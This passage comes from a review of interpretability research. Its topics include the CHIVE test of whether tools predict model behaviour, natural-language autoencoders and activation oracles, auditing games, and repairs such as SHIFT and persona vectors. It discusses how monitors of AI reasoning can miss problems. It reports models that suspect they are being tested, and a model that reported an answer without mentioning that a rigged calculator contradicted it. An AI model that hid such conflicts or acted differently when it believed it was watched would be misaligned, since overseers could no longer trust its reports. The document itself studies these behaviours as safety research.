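3. *Investigate.* An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. For each edit, it collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. *Verify.* A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard weak cases.

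In one case, Gemma-3-27B described code containing a function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

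The researchers use measured effects as the answer key because the agent's written explanations may be partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers drop claims that fall in between. The difference between two batches of 30 answers has a standard deviation of at most 13 points from chance alone, so a change of 50 is very unlikely to be noise. The false claims are hard to spot because they come from edits that the investigating agent had thought worth trying.

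The researchers then tested whether three tools help a predictor judge such claims. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also question an activation oracle, read the labels of active SAE features, or read a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of internal activity. Anthropic (2026) had used such an autoencoder to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

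None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a random true claim receives a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictor scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the autoencoder and 0.812 with the SAE. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the autoencoder. The result held for a second target model, for different numbers of tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

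The tools did change the predictor's answers, some for the better and some for the worse. With the autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, because the descriptions mostly made it more likely to answer "no effect". In one conversation, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

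The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of the 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information, but adding them to the prediction made from the conversation improved the score by only 0.001.

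This comparison also avoids a flaw in other tests of activation oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from a model's activity and answer from that text, without reading anything about the model's reasoning. CHIVE's predictor already has the text, so an oracle that only recovers it can't produce any uplift.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

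The same experiments can serve as training data. The researchers showed two models their own past conversations and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about how an edit would change their behaviour. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 claims that Opus had investigated. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from about 40,000 that it had investigated itself, so it could not have simply absorbed a stronger model's knowledge.

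Both models improved substantially on new claims, including claims from a different source of conversations, and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on the same measure as before. They also improved on a task the training had not covered. The prompt contains a hint, such as the user's opinion or a professor's supposed answer, and the model has to predict whether removing the hint would change its reply.

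The detailed results are more mixed than the averages. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to nearly every question about hints. After training, on questions about whether someone had behaved badly, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the hint mattered and 9% where it didn't. There were equal numbers of each, so it was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for Opus. When the hints were in exam questions, it also answered yes in 53% of cases where the hint made no difference, and was right 65% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Opus. The larger model still answered no far too often. Its probabilities ranked the cases better than its answers suggest, so some of its errors come from the threshold it used for answering yes.

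A model can make good predictions about itself without self-knowledge. To test whether self-knowledge played a role, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. If a model could use information about its own internal state, it should have predicted itself better than the other model did. Neither did. The models probably learned which kinds of edit tend to matter, and nothing in this experiment suggests that they learned to use information about their internal states. However, other researchers found a self-prediction advantage in a narrower test with the same two models, so the question remains open.

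Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Qwen3.5-397B's explanations of its answers to hinted questions correctly identified the hint's role 68% of the time, up from 59%, but Qwen3-8B's did not improve. On other behaviours, the new explanations helped weak language models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

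### Why auditing games and CHIVE disagree

The same kinds of tools helped in auditing games but failed on CHIVE's claims. One possible reason is that training a model on a single narrow subject leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues could identify the subject from a model's activity on unrelated text. They argue that this was possible because every training example shared the subject, so the model learned to represent it all the time. When they replaced the part of the activity that carried this trace with the original model's, two of three models got worse at predicting their training documents and better at predicting ordinary text, a typical sign of overfitting. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text during training removed most of the advantage, and no agent's average grade then exceeded 2 out of 5. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw language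 model into a chatbot, left little or no trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the role of training more directly. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up. They adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, models given the same behaviour showed it about equally often. With four interpretability tools, some models were still much easier to read than others. Models that learned the behaviour as part of their ordinary training, or by imitating another model's answers, were often among the hardest. No other training method produced models that were consistently easy or hard to read across tools and behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that models trained on documents about a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained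 on demonstrations of it. A tool's success in one auditing game may therefore depend on how the model was trained.

Narrow training can't be the whole reason, though, because Pando's models also had narrow training and most tools failed on them too. The games also differ in what the auditor has to find. In Taboo, the auditor can succeed by looking for a concept that is active at the start of the model's reply but appears nowhere in the prompt. The secret word stands out because nothing else explains its presence. In Pando, all ten fields appear in every prompt, so none stands out. CHIVE's claims are similar, since the cause is usually something in the conversation. In both Pando and CHIVE, the auditor needs to know which of many visible things affects the output. We would expect these successes and failures if current tools were fairly good at showing that a concept is present but poor at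 showing what it does.

CHIVE's negative result also has limits. It covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, and the researchers kept only those they judged concrete, although including the rest did not change the result. Some of the remaining claims may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how far above 0.81 a predictor could have scored. The researchers also barred predictors from intervening on the model, because changing the prompt would amount to running the experiment and changing internal activity would come close to it. This restriction suits the test, but it excludes steering and patching, two of the main ways researchers investigate causes. All three tools in the experiment read activity, and none used gradient-based attribution, the one kind of internal tool that helped in Pando.

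### The case for tests nobody needs

Anyone able to run CHIVE's target model can find out what an edit does by trying it, so a tool that predicted the result perfectly would save only a little computing time. The researchers concede this, and argue that almost any test of such explanations will have the same weakness. The questions people most want answered, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested changed its behaviour, have no known answers, so researchers can't use them to check whether a tool works. They think the best available substitute is a set of questions of the same form whose answers can be checked. Success on these would be a reason to trust a tool somewhat more on the uncheckable questions, and failure would count against it.

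One objection to CHIVE is that it supplies the hypothesis in advance, whereas tools are for suggesting hypotheses that people can then test by other means. The researchers respond with four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training data. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older models that could not have read the published account. In every case, at least six out of ten attempts included the right cause among the first three guesses. If these cases are typical, hypotheses are easy to generate and the hard part is choosing between them, which is what CHIVE tests. But four cases are few, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. The researchers also acknowledge that tools may still be useful for suggesting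 what a planted behaviour might be, or for scanning large numbers of conversations.

The argument for proxies depends on how closely the checkable questions resemble the uncheckable ones. The example of a suspected test raises two questions. The first is whether the model represented the situation as a test. This concerns the presence of a concept, as in Taboo, and the successes in auditing games are some reason for optimism about answering it, if the traces in ordinary models are strong enough to read. The second is whether that representation changed what the model did, which is a causal question. CHIVE's results are relevant to the second question, and an auditor who has answered only the first should not report an answer to the second.

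## Forms of explanation designed to be tested

CHIVE takes explanation tools as they are and looks for questions whose answers someone can check. Researchers can also change the model or the explanation so that mistakes are easier to find.

### The case against existing approaches

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, divide the field into two camps and argue that neither has succeeded. *Post-hoc* methods, which include most heat maps, explain a model after it has been trained. *Intrinsic* interpretability restricts the model's design so that the explanation is part of the model, as in a decision tree.

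Madsen and colleagues object to intrinsic interpretability mainly because the restriction usually covers only part of a network. Attention, for example, is a weighted sum, but its weights may not show which words matter. The network applies them to internal signals, and in the older networks that Madsen and colleagues discuss, a recurrent layer may already have mixed the words together. A high weight at the position of "great" could therefore reflect the word "not" just before it. Similarly, modular networks answer a question by chaining named parts, such as "find", "filter" and "find-max-num". Anyone can read the chain, but each part is a black box that may not do what its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues add that most companies use general-purpose models and lack the expertise to build special ones.

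Madsen and colleagues argue against post-hoc methods by pointing out that researchers keep proposing methods that others then discredit. For instance, probes seemed to show that language models learn grammar, until critics got equally good results from untrained models and randomised data. Madsen and colleagues accept that a faithful post-hoc method may exist, but say that without guarantees nobody could recognise it.

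This record is less damning than it looks, because some of the criticism relies on tests with faults of their own, such as ROAR and comparisons between methods. A good method may have failed because the test was flawed. But that possibility strengthens their point about recognition. They also allow exceptions, such as drug discovery, where a heat map over a genetic sequence only suggests a hypothesis, which a laboratory experiment then tests.

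They describe three alternatives, all of which keep a general-purpose network and change how researchers train it:

- *Learning to explain faithfully*: researchers train the model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it.
- *Faithfulness measurable models*: researchers train the model so that anyone can easily measure the faithfulness of a whole category of explanations.
- *Self-explaining models*: the model outputs an explanation along with its answer.

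In early methods that learned to explain, one network selected a few words from a text, a second network predicted the label from those words alone, and researchers trained the two together. The selected words seemed certain to be a faithful explanation because the second network received no other input. But Jethani and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the selector can encode the prediction in its selection. For example, it might pick a comma from every review it classifies as positive and a full stop from every one it classifies as negative. The second network would learn this code and stay accurate, but the selector would be making the actual decision, and its reasons would remain unexplained. Training the networks separately prevents such a code, though the selector may still go wrong on unusual inputs.

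Based on cases like this, Madsen and colleagues warn that a new kind of explanation comes with new arguments for its faithfulness, and that researchers don't yet know where those arguments tend to fail. They recommend setting a measurable definition of faithfulness for each category of explanation and applying it to every method in the category.

### Training a model to accept missing words

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, built a measurable model for classifying text. They started from RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Models of this type usually train with 12% or 15% of the words hidden, whereas a deletion test hides anything up to 100%, and later training on complete texts may make the model forget how to handle gaps. Their procedure has three steps:

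1. *Train with gaps.* In each batch of training texts, leave half intact. For every text in the other half, draw a percentage between 0 and 100 at random and hide that share of its words.
2. *Check that the gaps are familiar.* Record the model's internal activity on randomly masked texts. Then mask texts according to an explanation, and test statistically whether the activity could come from the same distribution.
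3. *Score the explanation.* Hide the top-ranked 10% of the words, recompute the ranking on what is left, hide the next 10%, and continue until no words remain. Do the same with randomly chosen words.

If *p*(*t*) is the model's performance with a share *t* of the words hidden, the score is the area between the two curves:

score = ∫₀¹ [*p*_random(*t*) − *p*_explanation(*t*)] d*t*

A positive score indicates faithfulness, and a larger score indicates greater faithfulness. Recomputing the ranking helps with redundant evidence. In the earlier model where either x1 or x2 is enough, masking either feature alone has no effect. Once x1 is masked, though, x2 becomes decisive and moves to the top of the new ranking.

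On 16 datasets, training with gaps did not reduce performance on complete texts, although it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. It was sometimes unstable for the larger version of RoBERTa on two artificial reasoning tasks, where up to three in five runs failed to converge. When every word was hidden, ordinary classifiers did worse than always choosing the most common class, while those trained with gaps roughly matched that baseline. Only the models trained with gaps passed the familiarity check consistently, though a few failed it when every word was hidden, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to a shortage of fully masked texts in the reference data.

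The table gives scores for some of the methods on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Each score is the average gap from random masking, in percentage points. Some methods can distinguish words that support the answer from words that count against it, and the last column shows the result when they do.

| Method | Signs ignored | Signs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | −3.7 |
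| Integrated Gradients | 13.7 | 31.8 |
| Mask one word at a time | 16.6 | 51.6 |
| Zhou and Shah's beam search | – | 56.4 |

A method that keeps the signs can hide the words that support the right answer and leave those that oppose it, which pushes the model towards the wrong label. Beam search reached 187% of the supposed maximum score this way, because that maximum assumed that performance could fall no lower than it does with every word hidden. Methods that use masking also have an advantage because they measure importance by the same operation as the test. Their lead shows that they find the words whose absence matters most, which is only one meaning of importance.

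Training with gaps rules out the objection that the model's output changed only because damaged text was unfamiliar to it. Unlike ROAR, it also lets the evaluator test the network that people will use, if its owner agrees to train it this way, but it can't help with a classifier already in service. The familiarity check is reassuring but not conclusive, since a statistical test can miss a difference.

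A harder problem is that a network may treat masked and complete texts differently. Madsen and colleagues compare their procedure to training on two tasks at once, and nothing forces the network to solve both in the same way. Training on masked texts encourages the network to learn a fallback that it never uses on complete texts. The objection to ROAR about duplicate features therefore applies here too, except that the fallback is part of the original model instead of a separate substitute model.

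Madsen and colleagues welcome an explainer's ability to search for the best score, because it gives their model a built-in way to produce explanations. The images that Zhang and McMillan's optimiser exploited were far from ordinary, so making gaps familiar to the model may prevent that kind of exploit, but it doesn't fix a score that rewards the wrong thing. The method also applies only to classifiers built on masked language models, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to be harder to extend to models that write text from left to right.

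### Describing internal activity in words

Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders use a language model to turn another model's internal activity into sentences, so they can express a thought such as "the user seems to be testing me", which a ranking of words can't.

An activation oracle takes in some of the target model's activity and a question in ordinary language, and writes an answer. Researchers need correct answers to train it, so they use questions whose answers are clear from the surrounding text. For example, if the target's instructions tell it to speak like a pirate, researchers know the right answer to a question about its persona. An earlier paper, *LatentQA*, generated a dataset of such questions and answers and used it to train a decoder. Karvonen and colleagues later found that an oracle answers better if it first learns to reconstruct the text from the activity.

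Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the need for known answers limits an oracle's training. The oracle learns from questions that researchers can answer, but people then ask it questions they can't answer. Its accuracy on questions with known answers is evidence of its accuracy on the others only if the skill carries over.

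A natural-language autoencoder needs no answers. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* receives the activity *h* from one point in a text, inserted where a word's representation would normally go, and writes a description *z*. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activity. Training reduces the average error:

L = average of ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

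Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by explained variance, as SAE researchers do, and their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the same work, explains that the researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. They instead train the autoencoders for accurate reconstruction, which they use as a proxy for the quality of the description.

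### Why a fluent description can be wrong

The way the researchers prepare the verbalizer makes its descriptions fluent whether or not they are true. An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when given raw activity, so they first train it to produce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to that point. This step alone brings the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4. Later training improves the reconstruction but keeps the style of the summaries, including the short paragraphs and bold headings.

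The formula doesn't require the description to mean what it appears to mean, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by rewording descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

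A description can use words in their ordinary meaning and still be false. The descriptions contained many claims about the text that a reader could see were wrong, and the rate of these errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. This error was on topic, as most were, which may explain why training doesn't remove them. The reconstructor uses the whole description at once, so a wrong title from the right dynasty may still help it produce roughly the right activity. An irrelevant false claim does little harm if the reconstructor has learned to ignore it.

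The researchers deleted one claim at a time to see whether reconstruction could expose individual errors. Removing true claims worsened reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. Two other signs helped somewhat. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to such claims in their own work, but they could test these rules only on claims about the text. Claims about what the model believes may have a different error rate, and neighbouring descriptions can repeat a mistake because they come from the same verbalizer and similar activity.

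A more demanding test is to change the description and predict what the model will do. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time.

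That edit could just have promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but even numbers earned a reward according to the system prompt, and Opus almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and was more effective than a push in a random direction.

These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn an edited phrase into a direction that influences behaviour as expected. They are weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because the direction comes from the difference between two texts. Swapping "reward" for "penalty" in an invented description might have worked equally well. Comparison with random directions can't rule this out, but making the same edit to an invented description would be a good control.

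Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. There is no ground truth for a model's beliefs, so they checked whether these signs became more or less frequent when they should. Descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test conversations than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports the method, but some of the pattern could come from the verbalizer recognising text that looks like a test. The descriptions flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions could have picked up the topic from the text whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

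### From descriptions to monitors

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team was changing course. The team had long aimed at a full account of how networks work, but that has proved difficult, and it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating network activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

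This is urgent partly because reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

"Tractable" and "reliable" are different standards. A monitor can be useful even if many of its descriptions are partly wrong, as long as it points people to cases worth investigating. During the audit of Opus 4.6, for example, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the calculator. The researchers then traced the influence of SAE features on the reply and found evidence for this account.

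Such follow-up catches false alarms but not misses, because nobody investigates conversations that the monitor did not flag. The absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the monitor's developers have measured how often it misses known problems. Given CHIVE's results, a monitor's explanation of why a model acted deserves extra caution.

### Models trained to explain themselves

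Chatbots readily explain their own answers. Madsen and colleagues consider this the riskiest of their alternatives, because developers train such explanations on what human annotators think they should look like, and the annotators don't know how the model works. The training therefore rewards plausibility. One advantage is that the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle draw on everything that led to the answer, but the cross-training experiment with CHIVE's data found no sign that it does.

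A better training target is an explanation that makes testable predictions. In one case from *Would this change your answer?*, a user asked for a light-hearted comedy and the model wrote a story of psychological decline. The proposed explanation was that the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused this. If that is right, a milder phrase should restore the comedy, and "I love being accepted" did. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars in computing fees, so researchers can afford to produce thousands of checked explanations.

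Most earlier training used planted hints instead, like those in the self-prediction tests. If removing a hint changes the model's answer, researchers train the model to acknowledge that the hint influenced it. Otherwise, they train the model not to credit the hint. Hase and Potts (2026) used a version of this approach. *Would this change your answer?* reports that their method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 points in a more general setting with benchmark questions.

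Hints are an easy case because researchers know in advance both the possible cause and the behaviour it might affect. A model can do well by learning to spot sentences that look like hints, but this helps little on an ordinary question, where the cause could be any phrase or several phrases together. The general setting may also have left less room for improvement, so comparing the two gains does not precisely measure how much ability failed to carry over. Still, the 35-point gain is weak evidence of how well the model explains itself elsewhere. Training on CHIVE's more varied edits carried over better, though mainly to yes-or-no predictions, not written explanations.

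Even a self-explanation that passes every such test describes only behaviour. It identifies which part of the prompt affected the output, but two networks could respond to the same phrase through different internal steps.

### Explanations as proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, score an explanation by what it helps to prove. Someone who understands why a network succeeds should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. The proof begins with a theorem about a calculation *b* that takes a network's weights *w*. For any weights, the result is never higher than the network's true accuracy:

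*b*(*w*) ≤ accuracy(*w*)

Running the calculation on the actual weights then gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The explanation determines which shortcuts the calculation can use. A good explanation leads to a short proof with a minimum close to the true accuracy. The evaluation has to consider the proof's length as well, because trying every input gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding.

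They tested the idea on small transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The network pays most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to into the output. A proof can use this to handle inputs in groups. For each possible largest number, it assumes that the other numbers are the ones that would interfere most, and checks whether the network would still give the right answer. If so, the network is right on the whole group. Proofs of this kind need on the order of 64³ steps, about 262,000, or fewer. They guarantee a lower accuracy than checking every input would, because a group that fails the check counts as wrong even if the network gets most of its inputs right.

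Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave higher guarantees.

The advantage of this score is that a false explanation can't inflate the guarantee. If the network did not attend to larger numbers, many groups would fail the check and the guaranteed accuracy would drop, but it would still be a true minimum. However, the theorem only concerns the network's accuracy, so two different accounts of its mechanism might support equally good proofs. The researchers observed a link between good proofs and understanding but did not prove it. The theorem also needs an exact definition of a right answer and of how often each input occurs. Both are easy to state for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but not for giving honest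 medical advice.

Scale is the other obstacle. An explanation captures the main pattern in the weights but leaves a remainder with no recognisable structure, and the proof must assume that this remainder does as much harm as its size permits. Suppose that the right answer leads by 1.0 and that ten parts of a network each have a remainder that can shift the lead by 0.2. The proof must allow for a total shift of 2.0, so it can't guarantee that the network is right. If the shifts went in random directions, they would typically add up to only about 0.2 × √10, or 0.63, and the network would usually be right. Gross and colleagues identify the way these errors add up as a key challenge for the approach, and it gets worse as networks gain more parts.

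### What each form leaves on trust

The forms differ in what they claim, so evidence that would refute one may have no bearing on another.

| Form | What it claims | What would refute it | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking for a model trained with gaps | These words matter most to the output | Hiding them does no more damage than hiding random words | The network uses the words in a complete text as it does in a masked one |
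| Activation oracle's answer | The activity contains this information | Independent evidence contradicts the answer; errors on similar questions with known answers would also undermine it | Skill on known questions carries over to unknown ones |
| Autoencoder's description | The activity represents these ideas | The text contradicts the description, or independent tests of the model do | Claims about the model's beliefs are as accurate as the claims that people can check |
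| Self-explanation | This part of the prompt caused the behaviour | The behaviour stays the same when that part changes | The explanation also holds for edits that nobody has tried |
| Compact proof | The network is at least this accurate | Someone finds an error in the proof | The task and inputs in the theorem match real use, and the explanation behind the proof describes the real mechanism |

Claims about behaviour or accuracy are the easiest to refute. Readers must take more on trust when a claim is about what a model represents or believes, though such claims are often the most important in an audit. Researchers can rely less on trust by using a description to suggest a cause and then testing that cause with a different method.

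Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the Russian replies mentioned earlier, which came from an early version of Opus 4.6. One prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

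## Using interpretations to improve models

A developer who traces a model's unwanted Russian replies to faulty training examples can remove those examples, retrain the model and count how often it still answers in Russian. The count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. Some researchers want to judge interpretations mainly by repairs like this one, measuring their effect on outcomes that matter in themselves, such as a classifier's accuracy on patients from a new hospital.

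If the goal is a better model, an improvement is direct evidence of success. It is only indirect evidence that the explanation behind the repair was right, because the repair can work for unrelated reasons.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that estimated risk for pneumonia patients. It learned that asthma lowers the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care in the hospital whose records it was trained on. A doctor who sees this in an explanation knows the model is wrong, but needs a way to correct it.

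Ross and colleagues let the expert mark forbidden features, and they add a penalty for relying on them to the quantity that training minimises:

L = −Σ *y*_nk log *ŷ*_nk + λ₁ Σ [*A*_nd · ∂(Σₖ log *ŷ*_nk)/∂*x*_nd]² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where *y*_nk is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and *ŷ*_nk is the model's probability for that class. In the middle term, *A*_nd is 1 if the expert has ruled out feature *d* for example *n*, and 0 otherwise. This term grows when a small change to a ruled-out feature would change the model's log-probabilities, so training pushes the model to rely on other features. The last sum keeps the weights θ small.

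The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as forbidden, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network reached on digits without squares. They also added measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, so that the flower data helped to predict the diagnosis. Removing the flower data at test time cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

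The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose. Developers normally pick the setting that does best on held-out data, but if that data contains the same misleading squares, a model with no penalty would do best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about equal.

A gradient also measures only the effect of very small changes. The training squares came in ten shades, one for each digit. A network could avoid the penalty and still use the square to identify the digit if its output stayed constant near each shade and jumped between shades. Training on an interpretability signal can make that signal less informative, because the model may learn to satisfy it without changing how it classifies images. The test images with random shades check for this, since a network that still relied on the squares would have done badly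 on them.

When nobody knows which features to forbid, the researchers train one network, forbid the features with the largest gradients, train another, and repeat. An expert can then choose among networks that rely on different evidence. On the digits, the second network already matched the accuracy reached without squares.

### Removing unwanted features

Ross and colleagues' expert has to name the misleading input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT, in which a person looks for the problem among a classifier's internal features:

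1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's accuracy.
2. Read the passages that activate each feature, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier with those features still switched off.

They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the labels didn't show whether it should learn profession or gender. SAEBench later derived its SCR score from the same biographies. The circuit contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender. The table gives accuracy in percent on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50 is ideal.

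| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck (classifies by similarity to chosen concepts) | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
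| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. Marks and colleagues also point out that SHIFT alone did as well on profession as removing the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy according to the labels, which they take as a sign that their judgments were highly informative. But similar results were likely, because both sets came from the same 67 features, and any two sets of 55 out of 67 share at least 43. The last column is better evidence, since the human choice led there by 13 points.

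*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to validate the method, because a feature that only detects words such as "she" would be enough. The same post reports a much simpler repair, deleting gender-related words from the biased training data. With a different language model, a classifier trained on the edited data scored 92.7% on balanced data, compared with 89% for one trained on the original balanced set. These figures come from a single run, and the repair worked less well on Pythia, the model family Marks and colleagues used. Still, if deleting words is enough to remove the bias, SHIFT's success doesn't show that an SAE was needed.

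SHIFT's advantage over deleting words is that it can reveal a misleading signal nobody had suspected. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers had chosen gender as the signal themselves. A fairer test would hide the signal from the people reading the features, as auditing games do. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improved SHIFT's results on the same biographies with SAEs specialised for the subject, but it replaced human judgment with a search that uses accuracy on the balanced set. It therefore tested the SAEs' features, not whether people can find the signal by reading them.

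Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes concepts during training instead of afterwards. The researchers first look for directions in the model's internal activity that stand for an unwanted concept. While the model trains, they subtract the part of the activity *h* that lies along each such direction *v* (of length 1):

*h* − (*h*·*v*) *v*

The model then can't use the concept to fit the training data, so training is less likely to strengthen it. The subtraction stops after training. The main test was on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut such answers about tenfold compared with ordinary training on the same data, without making the model worse at the task it was trained on.

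### Steering training with internal directions

Persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. To find one, the researchers have the model answer the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it. The persona vector is the model's average activity in the first case minus its average activity in the second.

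One use is to add the vector to the model's activity during training and leave it out afterwards. The added vector already pushes the model towards the trait, so if the training data reward sycophancy, the weights need to change less in that direction. Concept ablation also reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait, but it does so by making the direction unavailable. Subtracting the vector after training suppressed the trait too, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge more than adding the vector during training did.

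The vectors can also help to filter training data. The researchers compare each training answer with the model's own answer to the same question, and flag training answers that lie further along the vector. This depends on the vector tracking the trait. Across many training runs, the shift in a model's activity along a vector correlated with how strongly the model showed the matching trait afterwards, at 0.76 to 0.97. Correlations between vectors and other traits ranged from 0.34 to 0.86. Because these ranges overlap, a vector may partly predict a general change in the model. If so, a sycophancy vector is evidence about sycophancy in particular only to the extent that it correlates more strongly with sycophancy than with other traits.

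### When a wrong explanation works as well

Repairs need controls, such as comparing a vector with the wrong trait. Research on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images, shows why most clearly. Such models often ignore the image and give whatever answer was most common for that type of question in training. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by making different answers common in the test set. Two methods, HINT and SCR, were meant to correct this by training the model to be sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant, and they raised test accuracy by eight to ten points.

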